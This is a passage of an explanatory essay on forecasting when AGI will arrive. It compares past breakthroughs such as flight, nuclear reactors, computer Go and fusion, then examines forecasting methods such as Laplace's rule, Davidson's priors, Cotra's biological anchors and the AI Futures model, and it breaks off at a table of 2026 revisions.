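The Wright brothers and the physicists who first released nuclear energy knew no better than today's AI researchers how long success would take. Some of them thought it was decades further off than it was, while researchers working on fusion power expected success decades too early. It helps to date the understanding and the tools separately in each case, because they often arrived many years apart.

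### Powered flight

By 1809 the English engineer George Cayley had worked out the basic design of an aeroplane, with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion. At the end of the century, builders still lacked reliable figures for lift, a way to balance and steer in the air, and a light enough engine.

In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider with about 300 square feet of wing in North Carolina. They had calculated its lift with the usual formula:

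$$L = k\,A\,V^2\,C$$

*A* is the wing area, *V* is the airspeed, *C* depends on the wings' shape and angle, and *k* is a constant for the pressure of moving air. Engineers had used 0.005 for *k* since the eighteenth century (in pounds, feet and miles per hour). The Wrights later found that it was about 0.0033, so the formula had overestimated lift by about 50%.

The Wright brothers' 1901 glider flew a record 389 feet, but Wilbur thought the summer a failure. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* reproduces his written account, in which he recalls predicting that people would fly some day, but that it "would not be within our lifetime". The famous version comes from a 1908 speech in France, in which he said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. Orville remembered "a thousand years". Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, points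 out that Wilbur gave the 1908 version after he had succeeded, and that the original remark may only have expressed frustration. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so a lifetime and 50 years are not far apart, and he probably did say something of the kind, though only in private and after a bad summer.

Wright's public analysis was much more accurate than his belief, weeks earlier, that flight was 50 years away. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a talk to engineers in Chicago that September, Wright (1901) named balance and steering as the main unsolved problem and called the other difficulties minor.

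In the autumn of 1901, the Wright brothers measured the lift of about 200 model wings in a home-made wind tunnel. In 1902 they gave their glider a movable rudder, which solved the steering problem, and over the next winter their mechanic built a light petrol engine in about six weeks. On 17 December 1903 they flew under power for 59 seconds. They had learned the last of what they needed to know about a year before the flight, and had the engine only months before it.

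People outside the Wright brothers' workshop knew far less. Ten weeks before the first powered flight, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years (quoted in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*). By October 1905 the brothers could stay up for half an hour, but they were still unknown to the press and public, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe*, attributes this to disbelief, since the Wrights had not hidden their flights.

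### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, quotes the report in *The Times* and defends the remark, because Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. When a proton split a lithium nucleus, the reaction released about 70 times the proton's own energy. But at that energy only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus, so the beam used roughly 15 million times as much energy as the reactions released.

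The defence is only partly convincing. According to *Nature*'s report of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), it was already certain that the neutron would be "a very powerful weapon of research". Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them as it does protons. According to a biography quoted by the editors of Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), Rutherford doubted that people would ever control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford privately took the possibility seriously and played it down because he feared a new weapon. If so, his public statement is poor evidence of what he believed.

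Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a newspaper. As he crossed a London street, he realised that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. The number of neutrons would double at each step, reaching about 10²⁴ after 80 steps. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent that included the idea of a critical mass, the amount of material needed to keep too many neutrons from escaping.

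Szilard understood the principle of a nuclear chain reaction but didn't know which element would work. A published error in the mass of helium misled him into suspecting beryllium. He thought of hiring somebody to test all 92 elements, but could not interest other physicists in the idea. His patent application had mentioned uranium as an unstable element. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium in 1934 and split it, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not find the evidence that uranium splits until December 1938.

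*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes how, early in 1939, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi first answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant the possibility was remote, and put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The main uncertainty was whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits. By the spring, several groups, including Fermi's, had shown that it does.

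The remaining problem was to find materials that did not absorb too many of those neutrons. Fermi's team measured its progress with a number called *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Their early arrangement of uranium and graphite had a *k* of about 0.87 in the autumn of 1941. With purer materials, *k* was just above 1 by the summer of 1942, and the reactor ran on 2 December. Herbert Anderson, who helped build it, counts eight years from Szilard's invention to the working reactor.

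### Computer Go

Go is a board game in which a player usually has about 200 legal moves, so a program cannot look far ahead by trying them all. In 2014 *Wired* magazine asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a computer would beat a top professional without a handicap. He guessed maybe ten years but said he did not like making predictions. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

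Coulom had good reason for his estimate. A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number of stones measures the gap in skill. Programs needed nine stones to beat a professional in 2008 and four in 2012. In 2014 Crazy Stone still needed four, so progress seemed to have stalled.

Most of what AlphaGo needed already existed, however. The best programs used a method that Coulom himself had introduced in 2006, in which the computer plays out many quick games from a position and favours the moves that tend to win. These programs were bad at judging which moves were worth considering. DeepMind added a neural network that proposed promising moves and another that estimated who was winning. In December 2014, two research groups, one with members from DeepMind, published networks that predicted experts' moves about half the time. Someone who read those papers could have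 shortened the ten-year forecast, but probably not to 15 months.

DeepMind also had far better tools than an academic working alone. Google had bought the company in January 2014, and the version of AlphaGo that played the European champion ran on more than 1,000 processors and 176 graphics chips.

### Controlled fusion

Fusion is the opposite case, because physicists understood the basic reaction long before anyone could make useful power from it. By 1939 they knew that the sun shines by joining light nuclei. The easiest reaction to use on Earth joins two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, to make helium and a fast neutron. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be hotter than the centre of the sun. No solid container can hold fuel that hot, so most designs use magnetic fields instead.

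In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how well a machine must hold its heat to release more energy than it loses. In the modern version for a magnetic machine, the fuel keeps itself hot when

$$n\,T\,\tau \gtrsim 3\times10^{21}\ \text{keV s m}^{-3}$$

Here *n* is the number of fuel nuclei in a cubic metre, *T* is their temperature in units of about 11.6 million degrees, and τ is how long the fuel would take to lose its heat. A typical design has an *n* of 10²⁰ and a *T* of 15, or about 170 million degrees, so the fuel must hold its heat for two seconds.

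Physicists already had a formula for what a fusion reactor must achieve in the year that Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic programme, predicted controlled fusion power within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft said he was 90% certain that ZETA, a machine at his British laboratory, had produced thermonuclear fusion. The laboratory withdrew the claim a few months later. In 1976 American planners gave dates between 1990 and 2005 for a demonstration power plant, depending on the budget, and no date for the lowest budget. Congress never funded the faster plans, so those dates are better read as forecasts that depended on funding that never came.

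Progress in fusion was also easy to measure. From about 1970 to the mid-1990s, the best value of *nTτ* doubled roughly every 1.8 years. In 1996 a Japanese machine reached about half the required value, and at that rate the full value would have been reached in 1998. No magnetic machine had reached it by 2025. The next step needed a much larger machine, ITER in France, which its builders first planned to switch on in 2016. In 2024 they postponed running it with deuterium and tritium until 2039.

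Besides hot enough fuel, a fusion power station needs walls that can withstand damage from fast neutrons and a way to make its own tritium from lithium, because tritium is so rare. In December 2022 an American laser experiment released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules of electricity.

The table compares the four cases.

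| Case | Basic principle | Last missing knowledge | Last missing tools | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1809 | Lift and steering, 1901–02 | Light engine, 1903 | 1903 |
| Nuclear reactor | 1933 | Uranium releases neutrons, 1939 | Pure uranium and graphite, 1942 | 1942 |
| Computer Go | 2006 | Networks that judge moves and positions, 2014–15 | Many graphics chips, by 2015 | 2015–16 |
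| Fusion power | By 1939 | Conditions for net energy, 1955; how hot fuel leaks, still incomplete | Large magnets, durable walls, a tritium supply | Not yet |

In the three successes, people finished the job within about four years of finding the last piece of knowledge they needed. Fusion has so far taken more than 70 years since Lawson's formula. The time and money each attempt takes probably explain part of the difference, since the Wrights could rebuild a glider over a winter and ITER has been under construction for well over a decade. AI developers can train a large model in months, so their work is more like the Wrights' in this respect, although the largest training runs are becoming very expensive.

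### Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no warning

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses the examples of Wright and Fermi to argue that people should not wait for a clear sign before preparing for AGI. He writes that when researchers do not see how to do something, their ignorance feels the same whether success is 50 years away or two.

The earlier example of a single missing idea, with a 2% chance of discovery each year, quantifies this. After ten fruitless years the median wait is still 34 years, as it is even on the day before somebody has the idea. A forecaster who says "34 years" that day has made no mistake in reasoning. The example fits Szilard's position in 1934 fairly well, but it fits the Wrights after 1901 less well, because they had a short list of known problems and were solving them.

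Yudkowsky also argues that a technology arrives when the best-informed people can build it, while most forecasts come from people who know less. By September 1942 Fermi could see from *k* that the reactor would work, but a physicist outside the secret project might have thought it decades away. Insiders could forecast quite well. In July 1941 a British committee told its government that material for an atomic bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Insiders may now have a similar advantage in AI, since METR's staff saw evidence inside Anthropic that the public cannot see.

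He also argues that researchers tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work is today, even though later tools make the same work easy. In 2017 he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. That is a good reason not to treat present difficulty as a forecast, but it doesn't show that better tools will be enough. Commercial fusion power still doesn't exist, although researchers have far better computers and magnets than Bhabha did.

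Yudkowsky suspects that many confident long forecasts aren't based on any model. At a conference he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who mostly agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers: a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. (In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy.) Programs then scored 50% to 60%. A result of up to 70% appeared within months, and by the second half of 2019 the best language models scored about 90%. The Winograd prediction seems to have narrowly held for its two years.

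The title of the essay refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room:

- Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke.
- Of the students who sat with two actors told to ignore it, 10% did.
- When three real participants sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups.

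If each member of a group had acted as the lone students did, the chance of at least one report would have been

$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%$$

The observed rate was 38%. Yudkowsky thinks people stay calm because they don't want to look frightened, then take one another's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. He thinks a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that leaving won't be embarrassing. He expects nothing comparable for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it until it exists.

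They can dispute the signs partly because an impressive result can mean either that AGI is closer or that the task was easier than people thought. Yudkowsky thinks that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess was easier than they had supposed, and little about AGI. AI's first feats will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He took AlphaGo more seriously because its methods were more general, but admits that nobody knows how many years before AGI such a victory should come.

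### How far the historical cases support him

The cases are not a fair sample. Yudkowsky and Toby Ord, who uses several of the same stories, wanted examples of experts who were too pessimistic, and Aird notes that one can find such examples whether experts are usually right or usually wrong. If experts had said that 1,000 technologies were far off and been right 99% of the time, there would still be ten failures to write about. People who said in 1850 that flight was decades away were right, but their predictions don't get retold. One could also easily pick cases where experts were too optimistic, such as fusion power.

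Some of the cases are also weaker than they first appear. Yudkowsky describes Fermi as 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, which restates the 10% chance Fermi gave it in Rabi's story. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this forecast alone cannot show that Fermi judged badly. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said a year later that nuclear power was 50 years off, but says he has lost the source. Rutherford's dismissive speech helped provoke Szilard's discovery, so it was not a coincidence that they came so close together.

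A comment under Aird's essay argues that this last point makes technology look less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his own speech would send somebody looking for a chain reaction. Another comment argues that if experts say "remote" when they mean 10%, the public still cannot learn from them how near a technology is. Both replies are fair. The cases show that confident dismissals by experts can be badly wrong, but they don't show how often this happens.

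Another reply is that AI progress is measured much better than progress in most earlier technologies was. Forecasters can follow METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index from one model to the next, whereas a newspaper reader in 1903 had nothing similar for flight. This is a good answer to the claim that everything will look the same until AGI arrives, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody can tell when that will be. Fermi knew that he needed a *k* above 1, but nobody knows which time horizon amounts to AGI. Even with a known target and a steady trend, progress in fusion stopped at about half the required value because the next machine cost so much. In Go, the measured trend went flat just before the breakthrough.

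Katja Grace (2021), who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, rejects the comparison with fire alarms. She points out that people often ignore real ones. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the person sitting among actors stayed in the room even though an alarm also rang. She agrees that embarrassment makes groups too slow to react, but expects concern to grow gradually, even without one decisive sign, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking foolish.

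Events since 2017 support parts of both views. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI has passed several of the milestones that people proposed as warnings, and few took them as signs that AGI was imminent. Experts still disagree widely about the date, as Yudkowsky predicted. But public concern rose after ChatGPT's release, as Grace's account would suggest. Yudkowsky also imagined that in the last years before AGI, sceptics would still point out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, at least in part, so either AGI is very near or the abilities are arriving in a different order from what he imagined.

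### Popper's argument that nobody can predict new knowledge

Popper gave a more general reason why breakthroughs are hard to foresee. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover in future.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

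The second step rests on the logical point that predicting a discovery in full requires stating what it is, which amounts to making it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. Asked what a wheel is, the person describes a rim, spokes and an axle, and has thereby invented it.

If AGI needs a new idea, Popper's argument means that nobody can say today what that idea is. A forecaster can still give a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, because that is a claim about the date and doesn't require describing the idea. H. G. Wells made a similar forecast for nuclear energy. His 1913 novel, which Szilard had read, describes atomic bombs and dates the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, within months of the real discovery. Wells could name a date even though he could not have explained how to make a chain reaction.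 The date was a lucky guess, since he also placed the atomic war in 1956.

The rate of discovery is easier to estimate when many discoveries are involved. If AI researchers find an average of 100 small improvements a year, each independent of the others, the number in a given year will usually fall between 80 and 120. A forecaster can predict this without knowing what any of the improvements will be. If progress instead needs one large idea of a kind that appears once every 20 years on average, the 90% range for the wait is one to 60 years. Most gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms have come from small changes, so Popper's argument is no objection to extending that trend for a few years, but we can't tell from the trend whether small changes will add up to AGI.

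Researchers can sometimes estimate how long even a single discovery will take if they can list the possible answers. Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, but there were only 92 to test, including uranium, which can sustain one. An assistant testing one element a week would have finished in less than two years. AI researchers who believe that one idea is missing have no comparable list of candidates.

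## Models that calculate an arrival date

Forecasters can calculate an arrival date for AGI even if they cannot list candidates for a missing idea. Some models use only how long people have been trying to build it. Others estimate how much computation AGI needs and when somebody will be able to afford it, and the newest also include the effect of AI on AI research. Which kind of model is suitable depends on whether the main obstacle is a missing idea or missing tools. All of them turn a few uncertain judgements into a precise-looking year, so it helps to know which judgements affect the result most.

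### Laplace's rule

The earlier example of a missing idea fixed the yearly chance of finding it at 2%, so years of failure taught the forecaster nothing. In practice nobody knows the chance, and each year without success is evidence that it is low. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century how to use such evidence. Suppose the yearly chance of success, *p*, could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the start. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then

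$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Dividing the value for *n* + *m* failures by the value for *n* gives the probability that the next *m* years will also fail. The chance of success within those *m* years is therefore

$$1-\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}=\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Historians usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 10/81, or about 12%, that it will arrive within the next ten. But 1956 is only one possible starting point:

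| Start of the count | Failed years by 2026 | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1943, first mathematical model of a neuron | 83 | 11% |
| 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% |
| 2000 | 26 | 27% |
| 2012, success of deep learning on photographs | 14 | 40% |

Dating the start of serious work on AGI to deep learning instead of the Dartmouth workshop more than triples the estimated chance of AGI. The length of each trial matters much less. Counting 840 failed months instead of 70 failed years raises the estimate only from 12.3% to 12.5%.

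The rule's initial assumption about probabilities is a worse problem than its starting date. It treats a yearly chance of 90% as being as plausible as one of 1%, so in 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. It also uses no facts about the technology. Counting from Lawson's formula of 1955, it gives commercial fusion power about a 12% chance of arriving within ten years, the same as AGI.

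### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% chance of success in the first year. His AGI can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. If the first-year chance is 1/*X*, the simplest version of his model gives the chance of success in the next *m* years, after *n* failures, as

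$$\frac{m}{X+n+m-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. Davidson prefers an *X* of about 300, with 100 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. He chose these numbers by considering groups of technologies that AGI might belong to, such as ambitious but feasible ones that a serious scientific field is trying to build. With an *X* of 300 and 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the model gives a 16/379 chance, or about 4%, of AGI by the end of 2036.

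With this starting point, decades of failure reduce the chance of building AGI within a 16-year period only from 5.1% to 4.2%, whereas under Laplace's rule they reduce it from 94% to 20%. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far off. A forecaster who puts the chance by 2036 well below 5% must have expected, before anyone started work on AGI, that it would take centuries.

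Calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count, since AI has many more researchers and much more computing power than it had in 1956. Davidson therefore tried treating each fixed percentage increase in total research work as a trial, and did the same with the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so the 16 years to 2036 would contain many more trials than under a steady count. These are his results for the chance of AGI by 2036:

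| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| An increase in total research work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He gives each row a weight of 30% and reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The central column then averages to about 8%, which is also his overall estimate. Other settings he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%. He says he set the weights by intuition.

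Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the framework as a sequence of trials, each of which might produce AGI. A commenter on the article objects that research has no identifiable "first trial", so the probability assigned to it means nothing. Davidson answers that the trials are a convenience, and that the model can be read as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI requires. This keeps the mathematics valid but makes it clearer how much depends on judgement. Choosing an *X* of 300 amounts to saying in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 300 years, and the historical record can't establish whether that number should have been 100 or 1,000.

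Another comment, on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, argues that the approach makes AGI look too distant. Interest in the question grows as AGI approaches, so most people who ever ask when it will arrive must ask shortly before it does. If the number of people asking grows exponentially, half of them ask during the last doubling. But a fusion researcher in 1958, when that field was also growing fast, could have reasoned the same way and would have been badly wrong.

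Davidson designed the 8% estimate for an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly figures on researchers and computing power, plus the news that AGI has not arrived. This person would not know that AI can now write software or prove theorems, which is most of the evidence that people disagree about, so the 8% is unsuitable as a forecast today.

### Lindy's law and the next big idea

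In 2026, Scott Alexander applied a simpler base rate to the claim that AGI needs a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog, uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Suppose *T* years have passed since the last comparable advance, and that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between that advance and the next. The chance of waiting more than *x* further years is then

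$$P(\text{wait}>x)=\frac{T}{T+x}$$

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so *T* is 9. The next idea of that size then has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, 50% within nine, 75% within 27 and 90% within 81. Alexander also considers an idea as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, and calculates a 25% chance of it arriving within about five years. He concludes that even people who think language models are a dead end should take AGI by the early 2030s seriously.

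Lindy's law is almost the same calculation as Laplace's rule. If the trials in Laplace's rule become very short, its formula becomes *m*/(*n* + *m*), which is Alexander's formula. He gets much earlier dates because he counts from the last success in 2017 rather than from the beginning of the field.

The result therefore depends on which advances count. Alexander's list of landmarks includes models that reason before they answer, which he dates to 2024. Counting from that date, the next advance has a 25% chance of arriving within eight months. The list also has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network with several layers) in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the law in 1977 would have expected an even chance of the next advance by 1987, but it arrived in 2010. Under the law, a wait that long had a 23% chance, so the gap doesn't refute it, but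 two or three gaps are far too few to test the law.

Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than Lindy's law implies, because the field now has far more researchers and AI is beginning to help them. Good ideas may be getting harder to find, but he thinks growth in the number of researchers has usually offset this. He also expects little delay between finding a new paradigm and using it fully, because the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent mostly on building larger systems, and the data centres now exist.

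His calculation estimates when a new paradigm will arrive, not when AGI will. The next idea as important as the transformer might solve continual learning but leave some other problem unsolved. If there is an even chance that this idea is the last one needed, the 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years becomes about a 12% chance of AGI. That is still too high to ignore, which is enough for Alexander's argument.

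### Cotra's biological anchors

If computing power is what's missing, a forecaster can estimate how much AGI needs and work out when somebody will have it. Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution's. The summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* has roughly these steps:

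1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network that does as much, using the methods of 2020.
3. Reduce that figure each year as algorithms improve.
4. Find the year in which falling prices, a growing economy and a greater willingness to spend make the training run affordable.

The second step is the hardest, because nobody knows how much training such a network needs. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, her "anchors", and gave each a weight:

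| Anchor | What training has to match | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with longer tasks | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting up to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
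| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems throughout evolution | 10% |

She kept the other 10% for the possibility that AGI needs more than any of these. The horizon is how long the network must act before it finds out whether it did well. (METR's time horizon measures the tasks that a finished system can complete.) The requirement is roughly

$$C \approx F \times H \times D$$

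where *F* is the network's operations per second, *H* is the horizon in seconds and *D* is the number of attempts it needs to learn from. Raising *H* from one second to one year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million.

Cotra's weighted average estimate was about a trillion times the effective compute of the largest training run of 2020. Her median date for when someone could afford that much was in the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, partly because she now had in mind a lower bar, AI that could automate much of AI research, and partly because training on short tasks seemed more likely to be enough.

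### How the anchors compare with later training runs

Training runs have already partly tested the human-lifetime anchor. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, and Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 500 times as many. Neither model was an AGI, so matching the computation of a human life has not been enough. Cotra had already adjusted this anchor upwards because neural networks learn less efficiently than brains, and even then gave it a weight of only 5%.

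Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the anchors held up better than the growth rates. In 2025 John Crox compared the growth that Cotra's model assumed with what Epoch AI had measured since:

| Yearly growth factor | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

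A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and under 12 years at 10.7 times a year, which would move the date from 2042 to 2032. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected spending growth to slow.) Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 2033, so that figure caused most of the error.

Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on that input. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 result had fallen 44-fold by 2019, equivalent to halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI because the image researchers could aim directly at a narrow target. Later work showed that measured progress varies about tenfold between tasks, and is slower on easy tasks where people have already found the obvious improvements, such as image recognition.

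A model can be right about most things and still miss by 20 years. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained early on that Cotra's elaborate calculation depended on one or two weakly supported numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, pointed out that she had used single values for important growth rates where she should have used ranges. Partly as a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by the dates that many forecasters now give as their medians.

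Alexander finds it encouraging that correcting two inputs brings the model close to present opinion. But present opinion could be wrong, since AGI has not yet arrived, and many people formed theirs by looking at the same growth in computing power. He also argues that the choice of anchor matters little, because dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the average. But a forecaster who was sure of a one-second or a one-year horizon would give a quite different date, because a factor of 30 million in the requirement adds about seven years even at the measured growth rate.

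Yudkowsky made a more basic objection. He thought the amount of computation in brains or evolution was a poor guide to how much AGI needs, since a machine could work quite differently. He also expected AGI sooner, because he expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the model is better at setting a bound than at pinpointing a date. If today's training methods would work with enough computation, AGI should arrive by the year that much computation becomes affordable, and a better method could only bring it forward.

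The bound holds only if those methods would work. A data centre that performs as many operations as a brain still needs a program that uses them to think, and anyone who believes the program requires an undiscovered idea has no reason to accept any of the dates. Cotra's report stated this assumption openly. The assumption fit the following six years better than many people expected, because increases in computing power and steady refinements produced most of the progress, but they have not yet produced AGI.

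### Adding the effect of AI on research

Cotra's model left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI development. Davidson added it in 2023. In his model, AI can do a growing share of the tasks in research and in the wider economy as effective compute rises. Each newly automated task frees people to work on the others, which leads to better algorithms and more chips, and these raise effective compute further. He calculated that this moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the same model, the date became 2030.

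The feedback saves less time than one might expect because it comes late. Suppose AGI needs another 10,000-fold growth in effective compute, which at ten times a year would take four years. If AI doubles the pace after the first two factors of ten and doubles it again after the third, the total is

$$1+1+0.5+0.25=2.75 \text{ years}$$

AI made no difference until half the factors of ten had passed. A forecaster who thinks AI already speeds up research considerably will get a much bigger effect. How much AI speeds up research has become the main question for the AI Futures Model.

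The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published this model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the future into the automation of coding, the automation of research taste and an intelligence explosion. Research taste is the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that they soon far exceed human ability. Three milestones matter for its forecasts:

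- An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would choose AI alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Only the last of these is close to AGI. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that the first version of the model predicted the Automated Coder for May 2031 and superintelligence for July 2034. The headline gives 2031 as the date for AGI, although an Automated Coder does not have to be good at law or medicine.

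### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. This estimate was originally based on METR's time horizons, using the length of task an Automated Coder could complete and the date the trend would reach that length. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this method serviceable but weak because nobody knows which time horizon is long enough, and they added two alternatives.

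One way to estimate the score an Automated Coder would need on the Epoch Capabilities Index is to use revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so a forecaster can guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn and calculate the corresponding score. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

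The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. If this quantity keeps doubling every τ months, the wait for an Automated Coder is

$$t=\tau\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

where *U*₀ is the present uplift and *U*ₐ꜀ (the *U* with subscript AC in the formula) is the uplift at which a company could do without human engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The logarithm of 19 to base 2 is about 4.2, so the wait is about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives the following dates:

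| Changed input | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 4, as in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Present uplift 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 8 months | June 2029 |
| Required uplift 32 | September 2028 |

The uplifts of 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's later experiment with programmers, which probably understated the benefit. The required uplift matters least, which is the method's advantage over time horizons.

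The doubling time is much harder to establish. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the average reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lengthens this to about 3.5 months, because the later survey followed Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's previous trend. The doubling time is unaffected if employees always exaggerate the added part by the same factor, but the estimate is too short if they have become more enthusiastic. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because two researchers he respects thought progress was slower than the surveys implied.

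All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for each method himself. The update says its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their existing views.

The forecasters also adjust the model's output before publishing. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%. He suspects untrustworthiness could become the bottleneck if agents' technical skill improves faster than a company's ability to rely on them.

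### How the dates moved in 2026

The project's forecasters revised their dates three times during 2026. These are their medians:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
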